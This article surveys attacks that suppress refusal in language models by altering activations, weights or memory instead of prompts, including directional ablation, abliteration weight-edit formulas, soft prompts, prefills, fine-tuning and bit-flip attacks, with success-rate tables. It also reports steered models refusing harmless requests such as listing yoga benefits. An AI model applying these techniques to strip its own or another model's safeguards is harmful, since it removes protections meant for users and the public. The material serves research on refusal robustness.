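# Attacks on refusal inside language models that do not depend on prompt wording

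## What refusal is, and what counts as an attack that leaves the wording alone

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on chat models. Developers also train these models to turn down some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and researchers call this behaviour refusal. Much research since 2023 has looked at ways to get past it.

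Most of those ways are prompt jailbreaks, in which the attacker rephrases the request, wraps it in a story or adds something to it until the model complies. An internal attack leaves the text of the request unchanged and alters the numbers that the model computes with, either while the model runs or beforehand. Internal attacks make up a small part of the published work. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on language models, lists 316 kinds of jailbreaking and six kinds of attack in the category that includes removing refusal from inside a running model.

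### How developers train a model to refuse

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model processes huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and the developer gradually adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the text that actually came next. Little in this process teaches the model to decline anything. The resulting base model will often continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one.

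Refusal comes mainly from the training stages after pre-training. In the usual sequence described by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to imitate a smaller set of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. These stages curb harmful output but do not necessarily erase what the model learned in pre-training, and NIST notes that attackers can try to re-enable it.

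*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how OpenAI does this. For fine-tuning, a reasoning model receives a sensitive request together with the written safety policy for that kind of request, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model removes the unsafe answers. The model in training then gets the request without the policy and learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer, so that it can later apply the policy without seeing it.

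OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. That made refusal sensitive to phrasing. Yuan and colleagues give two requests for the same information about setting off firework material from a distance. o3, which had the older training, answered the request in neutral engineering language and refused the one with a more suspicious opening.

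For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the reward. Each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer that breaks the policy scores h = 0.9 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare apology with h = 0.2 and s = 1 gets a reward of 0.2, and a general overview that stays within the policy, with h = 0.7 and s = 1, gets 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the overview where the policy allows one, and towards a refusal with suggestions where it does not. An attack on a model trained this way can turn a cautious overview into dangerous instructions. Counting apologies would miss this change, because no apology disappears from the reply.

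Commercial services also have safeguards other than refusal. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, point out that providers of closed models can add filters that screen requests and replies. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever runs it can leave the filters out, so the only remaining safeguard is the refusal trained into the model.

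### Tokens, activations and weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. A chat program puts the user's message into a template with markers that show whose turn it is, and may put the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens.

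The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads. Each head compares the current token with the ones before it, gives each a weight, and brings over information from those with the most weight. This lets the vector for "it" carry information about the noun that "it" refers to. The second part is a small network, usually called an MLP, that processes each token's vector separately.

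Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step for one token and one layer in this way, leaving out some details such as normalisation:

x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 0, 2) when it enters a layer. The attention heads add (0.5, 1, 0), which makes (1.5, 1, 2). The MLP adds (0, −1, 1), so the vector leaves the layer as (1.5, 0, 3). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again,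 so each new token depends on the ones the model has already produced.

The vectors in this example are activations. The model computes them afresh for each input and doesn't use them after the reply is finished. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model computes, including which embedding belongs to which token, what each attention head picks out, and what each MLP adds. Training sets these billions of numbers, and they stay the same for every user until somebody changes them.

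Refusal depends on both the weights and the activations. The weights hold what the model learned in safety training, and when a harmful request arrives, they produce activations that make an opening such as "I'm sorry" very probable. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models of the time depended largely on a single direction in activation space, the refusal direction. Someone who can modify the activations or the weights can therefore interfere with refusal without changing the prompt.

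### Prompt jailbreaks

A prompt jailbreak changes the model's response by changing the prompt, without modifying the model. In a role-play attack, which NIST classes as a manual method, the user asks the model to take on a persona that conflicts with the safety rules. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which a second language model writes a prompt and repeatedly revises it after seeing the target's replies. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses a computer search to find a suffix, often gibberish to a human reader, that makes the model more likely to begin its reply agreeably when the user adds it to the request.

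Some of the many other attacks translate the request into a rare language or a simple code that safety training did not cover, and some approach the subject over several harmless-looking turns.

### The fixed-token test

An attack is internal, rather than purely a prompt jailbreak, if the rest of the intervention still changes the model's answer when the input tokens are held fixed.

Let x be the input tokens, M the model and P_M(y | x) the probability that the model gives reply y. A prompt jailbreak keeps M but replaces x with other text x*, so the probability of y becomes P_M(y | x*). An internal attack keeps x but replaces M with an altered model M*, so the probability becomes P_M*(y | x). If the original model refuses a request in 98 of 100 runs and the altered model refuses it in 5 of 100, the wording cannot explain the difference, because both models received the same tokens.

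"Input tokens" has to mean every token that the model did not generate itself, including the system prompt and the template markers. A person who runs a model at home and deletes the system prompt has changed the input, even if the user's request stays the same.

Chance also affects whether a model refuses. Programs usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Struppek and colleagues measured this as a baseline by sending each of 179 harmful requests 115 times with no attack. An updated version of the DeepSeek-R1 model gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that an intervention worked, and the test should compare how often the model refuses before and after the intervention.

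A few techniques pass the test without directly changing activations or weights. For instance, someone who controls how the program picks tokens can forbid the words that refusals tend to begin with. The network still computes the same probabilities for the first token, and only the program's choice of token changes. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* groups this kind of decoding manipulation with changes to activations. It seems better to reserve "internal attack" for interventions that both pass the test and alter activations or weights.

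*Activation Surgery* (2026) describes one of the clearest published examples of an attack that leaves the wording alone. Jenny, Dentan and colleagues take a request that a model refuses and write a harmless version that differs by as few words as possible. They run the model on the harmless version, then overwrite some of the refused request's activations with values from that run. The model still receives the original request, token for token, but the altered activations can lead it to answer.

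### Where an attack enters and what the attacker knew

The term "white-box attack" causes much confusion in this field. It can mean that the attacker changed something inside the model, or that the attacker studied the inside of a model to design an attack and then delivered it through an ordinary chat window. NIST keeps these apart by listing what an attacker can control separately from what an attacker knows. Control ranges from sending queries to modifying the model's parameters, and knowledge ranges from nearly nothing (black-box) to everything (white-box).

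An attack can enter at the tokens, the embeddings, the activations of later layers, the weights, or the memory hardware that stores the weights. The result of the fixed-token test depends only on where the attack enters. The attacker's knowledge doesn't affect the result, though it can greatly affect how hard the attack is to prepare.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between "input-space" attacks and "model tampering" attacks, which modify activations or weights. It lists both GCG and PAIR as input-space attacks, although GCG needs detailed access to some model's internals during the search and PAIR needs none. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes PAIR as setting two black-box models against each other.

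Attacks can also have the same effect but different entry points. Directional ablation removes the refusal direction from the activations each time the model runs. Abliteration edits the weights once, so that the model no longer writes along that direction. Arditi and colleagues show that the two are mathematically equivalent when the weight edit covers every component that writes to the residual stream. In practice, ablation requires the attacker to keep control of the running model, while an abliterated model is an ordinary file that anyone can copy and run.

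*Talk is (Not) Cheap* includes refusal ablation and activation steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) in a taxonomy of attacks on running models. It acknowledges a "scope tension", because a stricter definition that covered only the input interface would exclude them.

### Hard cases

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used gradients to find a suffix that makes a model more likely to begin its reply agreeably. A gradient measures how much a small change in each input would raise or lower some quantity, here the probability of an agreeable opening. Computing it exactly requires access to the model's weights. Working with small open models, the researchers used gradients to narrow down which tokens to try, tested the candidates, kept the best and repeated the process. The finished suffix was plain text,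 and it also worked to varying degrees on the closed chatbots of 2023, whose weights the researchers did not have.

GCG therefore requires access to a model's internals to design the suffix, but not to use it. The attack consists entirely of the tokens added to the prompt, so it is a prompt jailbreak. Its success on closed models still shows that releasing one model's weights can help people attack another.

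**A prefilled reply.** Here the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, usually something agreeable, and lets the model carry on from there. Struppek and colleagues write the next token as

y_{k+1} ~ P_M(· | x, ŷ_{1:k})

where x is the request and ŷ_{1:k} are the k tokens that the attacker has put into the model's mouth. They explain the effect by the way safety training works. It often raises the probability of refusal words immediately after a harmful request, and once the reply has begun with an agreement, a refusal is a much less likely continuation. With 23 ways of writing the opening they got harmful replies from all the open-weight models they tested, which covered six providers.

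Struppek and colleagues treat prefilling as separate from jailbreaks that alter the input, since the user's prompt stays the same. The fixed-token test still classes it as a prompt jailbreak, because the network processes the forced opening like any other tokens, the model did not generate them, and the attack has no effect without them. In a related attack, prefix injection, the user only asks the model to begin with an agreement. The model can fail to follow that request but cannot undo a prefill, although it can still change course later in the reply.

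**Soft prompts** are vectors attached to a model's input that need not match real tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens occupies only 100,000 points in the continuous embedding space, and most of that space corresponds to no word. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) kept the weights frozen, left the harmful instruction unchanged, and attached vectors optimised to produce an agreeable reply. The vectors could come from anywhere in the space, so the search is much easier than GCG's, which is limited to real tokens.

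Soft prompts are the most debatable case. A soft prompt takes up positions in the input sequence, as extra words would, but it changes no tokens and no text could reproduce it. Because the residual stream starts out as the embedding, the attacker is in effect setting the model's earliest activations. Soft prompts pass the fixed-token test, and Che and colleagues list them as tampering. If the attacker rounds each vector to the nearest real token and sends the result as text, the attack becomes a prompt jailbreak. Models that accept images are even harder to classify attacks for, because image frames also reach the model as continuous vectors and can steer it.

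**Fine-tuning** is an internal attack because it changes the model's weights rather than the prompts. An attacker can train a model further, on examples of compliance with harmful requests or sometimes on ordinary text, until it stops refusing. Unlike abliteration, this requires no theory of how refusal works. Training finds weight changes that reduce the error, and the attacker may never learn what they were. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which as few as ten examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. In their own tests with open models, fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps to undo methods for making a model forget dangerous biology. This result concerns suppressed knowledge rather than refusal, but it shows how little further training can be needed to reverse earlier training.

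**Memory faults.** A model's weights are stored in memory as bits, and disturbing the hardware can turn a 0 into a 1. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PRISONBREAK*, suppressed refusal in ten open models by flipping 5 to 25 bits in each, without changing any prompt. They did this to five of the models from a separate program on the same graphics processor, which is evidence that people can attack a model's internals without running the model themselves.

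### What access each attack needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes the techniques possible at each level of access. With queries alone, an outsider can try prompts by hand, search for them automatically, or reuse prompts that worked on another model. Changing activations or fine-tuning requires much more access, but not always a copy of the weights. Both are possible with what the paper calls "de facto white-box" access, which lets someone run any process on a model indirectly but not copy its parameters.

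| Attack | Where it enters | Does the design use a model's internals? | Internal attack? | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play, PAIR | Tokens | No | No | A chat window or ordinary programming interface |
| GCG suffix | Tokens | Yes, often those of a different model | No | A chat window to deliver it; some open-weight model to find it |
| Prefilled reply | Tokens of the reply | No | No | A locally run model, or a service that accepts prefills |
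| Soft prompt | Embeddings | Yes | Yes | Control of the running model |
| Activation steering, directional ablation | Activations | Yes | Yes | Control of the running model |
| Abliteration | Weights | Yes | Yes | Weights that the attacker can edit |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | No known mechanism | Yes | Editable weights, or a fine-tuning service |
| Memory faults | Memory hardware | Usually | Yes | A program on the same hardware as the model |

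Models with public weights are the easiest to attack internally, and nearly all published internal attacks use them. Stolen weights would work equally well once the thief had the hardware to run them. Che and colleagues include leaked models among the threats that tampering tests should cover, along with models that customers can fine-tune through a provider's service. In that case the provider keeps the weights, but the customer has some influence over them.

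An insider may be able to attack a model whose weights have been neither released nor stolen. Jenny and colleagues list places where someone could overwrite activations, including home computers, self-hosted servers, and research and engineering systems where staff routinely inspect a model's intermediate states. An intruder who takes control of the serving machine would have similar access. Either attacker's change could affect every user of the service, even though none of them had typed anything unusual.

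The provider of a closed model can also withdraw support for prefilling, but nobody can withdraw it from an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, does not support prefilled replies, and warn that a prefill can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October.

A person with only a chat window cannot carry out any of the internal attacks in the table. Whether these attacks are worth the extra access they require depends on how reliably they suppress refusal on current models and whether the resulting replies are useful. It also depends on whether a single edit works for every request, or only for some kinds of request or some families of models. Computing time and expertise matter too, though the first attacker may need most of both if others can copy the result.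 Detection matters mainly for hosted models, because someone who runs a model on their own machine can switch off any monitor. A company that serves a model to others needs to know whether a detector that measures activations along the refusal direction would register the change when every prompt in the log looks normal.

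## The refusal direction: how it is found, removed and added

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 forum post previewing their paper, Arditi and colleagues say they first searched for a refusal circuit, the connected components that turn detection of a harmful request into a refusal. They found its rough outlines but learned little from it. They then tried the simpler idea that many different harmful requests might produce the same internal feature, and that the model might refuse whenever that feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals and inserting it should cause them.

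"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested its method on 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far less capable than current ones, but much of the later research uses the same method.

### Finding the direction

An activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector r̂ of length 1, and the component of an activation x along r̂ measures how far x extends in that direction. This component is the dot product r̂ · x, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results.

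Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful requests from published test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They recorded the activations at the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. At that point the model has processed the whole request and is about to produce the first word of its answer. For each layer and each of these token positions, they subtracted one average from the other:

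r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Averaging mostly cancels out whatever is peculiar to single requests, such as their length or topic, and keeps what separates the two groups.

This produces many candidate vectors, one for each combination of layer and position. To choose among them, the researchers tried each on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Generating full replies would have been slow, so they added up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin the model's refusals. They converted this total, P, into log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. For example, a P of 0.95 gives about 2.9 and a P of 0.05 gives about −2.9.

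The researchers chose the vector whose removal lowered this score most on harmful requests, among those that met three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model more likely than not to refuse harmless requests, removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, and it could not come from the last layers. Directions in those layers may correspond to particular output words, such as the "I" in "I cannot", and removing one might block the word without affecting what led to it. The researchers later asked an edited model to repeat a standard refusal sentence, and it did, which suggests that the edit works on something more general than the phrasing.

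### Removing and adding the direction

Directional ablation subtracts an activation's component along the direction:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

If r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a harmful request produces the activation (3, 4, 2), the activation's component along r̂ is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Ablation subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), leaving (0, 0, 2). A harmless request that produces (0.5, 0.5, 2) has a component of only 0.7, and ablation changes its activation to (0.08, −0.06, 2).

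The ablation reduces the distance between the two activations from about 4.3 to 0.1. Later layers then receive nearly identical vectors, with little difference left to make the model refuse one request and answer the other. In a real model, the ablation leaves thousands of other dimensions unchanged. These still carry the details of the request, so the model can still answer it.

Arditi and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction after every attention and MLP step in every layer, for every token. If they had removed it only once, later steps could have added it back.

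Activation steering in the opposite sense adds the difference vector at its full length, in the one layer that it came from:

x′ = x + r

If r has length 4.3 in the example, adding it raises the harmless activation's component from 0.7 to 5, which equals the harmful request's component.

An attacker can also subtract r. This lowers the harmful activation's component from 5 to 0.7, where harmless requests normally lie, but it also lowers the harmless activation's component from 0.7 to −3.6, a value the model would rarely produce without intervention. As a result, when Arditi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, subtraction damaged ordinary text more than ablation did, though it suppressed refusal about as well. The model's average prediction error on its own harmless replies was 0.195 with no intervention, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction.

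### Why a weight edit can do the same thing

Each attention or MLP step ends with a matrix of weights, W, that turns the step's internal result t into the vector it adds to the residual stream. Abliteration applies the ablation formula to every column of W:

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

After this edit, no value of t can make the step write anything along r̂.

To see that this is the same operation as ablation at run time, let x be the residual stream before the step. The unedited step produces x + Wt. Ablating that sum gives

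x − r̂(r̂ · x) + W′t

If earlier ablations have already removed the direction from x, then r̂ · x is 0 and the middle term disappears. The result is x + W′t, the same as the edited step produces without any intervention.

For example, suppose the residual stream is at (0, 0, 2) and a step adds (1, 2, 1), making (1, 2, 3). The component along r̂ is 2.2, and ablating it leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 3). With edited weights, the step adds (−0.32, 0.24, 1) instead, which gives the same result. The two methods continue to match at later steps only if the edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream, including the token embeddings and any constant terms.

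Editing the weights is not equivalent to ablation at run time in some newer architectures. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, points out that several Gemma and OLMo models normalise a step's output after the matrix multiplication and before adding it to the residual stream. This normalisation rescales each entry by its own learned factor. If it doubled the second entry of (−0.32, 0.24, 1), the vector would become (−0.32, 0.48, 1), which again has a component of about 0.19 along r̂. The edited model's output therefore still contains part of the removed direction. Ablation at run time avoids this problem because it acts on the residual stream itself.

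### The effect on refusal

For the main test, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark covering ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. They gave each reply a refusal score, based on whether it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and a safety score, based on whether Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classed it as safe.

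Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the requests. Ablation reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies across the 13 models. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share classed as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

These figures imply that at least 14 of the 100 replies contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything the classifier judged harmful. Neither score is sufficient alone, because an edited model may give a harmless answer without refusing. For example, one model that was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat explained why it is round. In the opposite case, a model began by refusing and then gave harmful information.

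In the reverse test, the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless Alpaca requests, and the models began to refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) repeated both interventions and reports refusal rates for two small models. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation lowered refusal of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, and addition raised refusal of harmless ones from 2% to 75%. In a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion weights, the corresponding changes were from 85% to 4% and from 3% to 68%. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusal, but after it was added, the models still answered a quarter to a third of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and the results from these two models are stronger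 evidence that it is necessary than that it is sufficient.

The refusal direction seems to exist before safety training. When Arditi and colleagues ran the base versions of four models, harmful requests produced activations that pointed along the chat model's refusal direction, and harmless ones did not. They suggest that safety training connects refusal to an existing representation instead of building a new one. However, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that directions computed from base models transfer poorly to chat models. Removing the base model's direction from the Gemma chat model lowered refusal only from 98% to 87%. Both results could hold if the base model's activations for harmful and harmless text differ along the refusal direction but differ more along other directions.

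*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested ablation on four open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in the older chat models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that the written reasoning and the activations both contribute to refusal, which is likely one reason for the difference.

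### Is zero the right target?

Ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero, but Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that zero often doesn't mean "no refusal". Typical activations lie far from the origin, and harmless requests can have a substantial component along the refusal direction without causing refusal.

A linear function of an activation always gives 0 at the origin. An affine function adds a constant, which allows the zero point to be somewhere else. Marshall and colleagues put it at the average harmless activation, x₀, so that the degree of refusal is

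α = (r̂ · x − r̂ · x₀) / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of the difference vector. The average harmless activation then has α = 0 and the average harmful one has α = 1. To set α to any chosen value, they remove the old component, put back the harmless average and add the chosen amount:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x) + r̂(r̂ · x₀) + αr

Suppose the average harmless component in the earlier example is 0.7. With α = 0, the harmful activation moves to (0.42, 0.56, 2) and the harmless one stays at (0.5, 0.5, 2), whereas plain ablation would have shifted the harmless one too. With α = 1, both activations end up with a component of 5. Simple addition would instead raise the harmful activation's component from 5 to 9.3, because its result depends on the starting component.

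Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten open models, using another language model to judge whether each reply was a refusal. Their method controlled refusal more consistently than simple addition, though not perfectly, and worked best with values slightly below 0 and slightly above 1. The difference was clearest in a recurrent model from the RWKV family, which processes text through a running internal state instead of attention. Plain ablation made this model output random characters, while the affine version produced coherent text.

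*COSMIC* (2025) similarly objects that plain ablation also erases information that harmless requests express weakly along the direction. This evidently did little harm to ordinary output in the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied, so the constant term may matter much more in some architectures than in others.

### What else changes

Arditi and colleagues ran the edited models on standard benchmarks to check whether ablation had damaged their general abilities, which would make it a poor attack and weak evidence about refusal. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, ARC has school science questions, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite a popular misconception. The table gives scores before and after the weight edit for the largest model in each family.

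| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

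Most changes on the first three benchmarks were too small to distinguish from chance. The worst exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K.

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues think this is because the benchmark covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a model that tends to refuse will also tend to contradict the question. When they asked Llama 3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original model rejected the premise and the edited one offered possible motives. Truthfulness and refusal may also share some mechanisms. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found attention heads involved in both hallucination and refusal. But it also found that steering a model towards truthfulness weakened its refusals, whereas here the two fell together, so the overlap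 does not by itself explain the lower scores.

In later measurements on newer models, removing the refusal direction mostly reduced general ability only slightly. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion weights and, as a control, a random direction. The largest change on 1,000 MMLU questions was a drop of 2.1 points in Qwen3 32B, where removing the random direction made almost no difference. With 1,000 questions, part of that drop could be chance.

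Young made 42 edited versions of ten open models, using several methods, most of them based on refusal directions. The change in average score across five ability benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Losses on individual tests could be larger, and one direction-based edit lowered a Gemma 4 model's score on a coding test by 8.4 points. In 41 of the 42 versions, the edit also reduced refusals of harmless requests.

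Ablation harms the performance of reasoning models more than that of other models. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that it typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30%, so a score of 60 would fall to between 57 and 42.

Ability benchmarks can also miss changes in judgement. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave two open models and their abliterated versions the same evidence about 60 Polish shares and asked whether each share would rise or fall in the following week. The four models made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks of market data. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

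The edited Gemma 4 model still predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen3 model 7.4 points more often. The edited models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen3 and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Worse instruction-following is unlikely to be the cause, because the two Qwen3 versions followed the required format equally well. Fafuła took both edited models from one outside publisher, so the results may partly reflect how that publisher makes its edits.

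### What the direction might mean

The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of removing or adding the vector. Arditi and colleagues say that the vector itself might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. Their method cannot settle this, because the models also refused the harmful requests used in the averages. A vector for "this request is harmful" and a vector for "decline this request" would both show up in the difference between the averages. Yamaguchi and colleagues sorted requests by whether the model refused them, which comes closer to isolating refusal, but the refused requests will still tend to be more harmful.

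Some evidence suggests that the vector is a mixture. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split it into two parts in Gemma 2 9B. Suppressing features aligned with the first part cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal of requests about the model itself at 100%. Suppressing features aligned with the second part cut refusal of requests about the model to 35% and left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. Suppressing random features had no effect. However, much of the drop in refusal of requests about the model was a change in tone, as the model replaced formal refusals with vaguer deflections and disclosed little more than before.

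It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different kinds of requests that a model should not comply with. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five dimensions do not fully capture refusal in general contexts.

The interventions also do not show how a model computes the direction from harmful text or how it turns the direction into the words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues wrote in their forum post that they did not fully understand either step. Ablation would suppress refusal equally well whether a single attention head wrote the direction or hundreds of components each contributed a little.

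## Whether refusal is one direction or a circuit

The idea that refusal depends on a single direction can mean that changing one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off, that the model represents refusal along only one direction, or that a small circuit computes refusal. The ablation and addition experiments by Arditi and colleagues test only the first claim, which could be true even if the other two are false.

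Suppose a model has 100 attention heads that each respond to a different kind of harmful request. Each head writes its own vector, which determines the kind of refusal the model gives, and also adds a small amount along a shared direction r̂. The model refuses when the total along r̂ passes a threshold. Removing r̂ would stop every refusal, even though refusal would also involve a hundred other directions and no small group of heads would compute it.

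*SafeEvo* (2026) defines a refusal circuit more strictly, as a sparse subset of components, such as attention heads and MLPs, that can express refusal in isolation. A circuit can meet this definition without being necessary for refusal, because other components might still produce a refusal if it were disabled.

### Several directions that control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found refusal directions using gradients rather than by averaging activations. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and ablating it prevented them, while changing replies to harmless requests as little as possible.

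The resulting vectors suppressed refusal about as well as the difference between averages, with fewer side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA with no intervention, 52.8 after ablating the difference vector and 56.7 after ablating the optimised one. More than one vector can therefore be used to suppress refusal, and the difference vector probably carries some information that refusal doesn't need.

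The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), but not (0.6, −0.8, 0), because a negative amount of b₂ could work against refusal. A one-dimensional cone is just a single direction, while a cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many.

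Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check each cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated them one at a time. As the number of dimensions rose, ablating a direction more often suppressed refusal only weakly, especially in the smaller models. One possible reason is that larger models have longer activation vectors (5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one), which leaves more room for separate directions.

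Ablating one direction can change the component along another in later layers, even if the two are perpendicular. Suppose r = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and an activation is (1, 2). Ablating v gives (1, 0), which leaves the component along r at 1. But if the next layer adds the component along v to the component along r, the unedited activation becomes (3, 2) and the ablated one stays at (1, 0). After that layer, ablating v has reduced the component along r from 3 to 1.

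Wollschläger and colleagues compared the difference vector with an optimised vector perpendicular to it and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction not change the activations' alignment with the other in any layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal, although each further direction was less effective.

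In Gemma 2 2B, ablating these independent directions together worked better than ablating any one of them, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference vector. Ablating several difference vectors from different layers brought no such improvement. This is fairly good evidence that the independent directions affect different parts of the mechanism. However, the researchers optimised all of them towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

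Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, looked instead for closely related directions. They fitted a self-organising map to a model's activations on 4,000 harmful prompts. The map spreads a grid of points over the data so that neighbouring points cover neighbouring regions. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each point gives one direction per point, and a map with a single point gives approximately the usual difference vector. They then searched for the set of two to seven directions whose removal produced the most harmful replies.

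The table shows the attack success rate on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests.

| Model | No ablation | One direction | Best set of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 15.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4% | 81.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 45.6% | 74.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 12.5% | 88.1% | 93.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.1% | 78.0% | 96.0% |
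| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 38.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B with an added defence | 0.0% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

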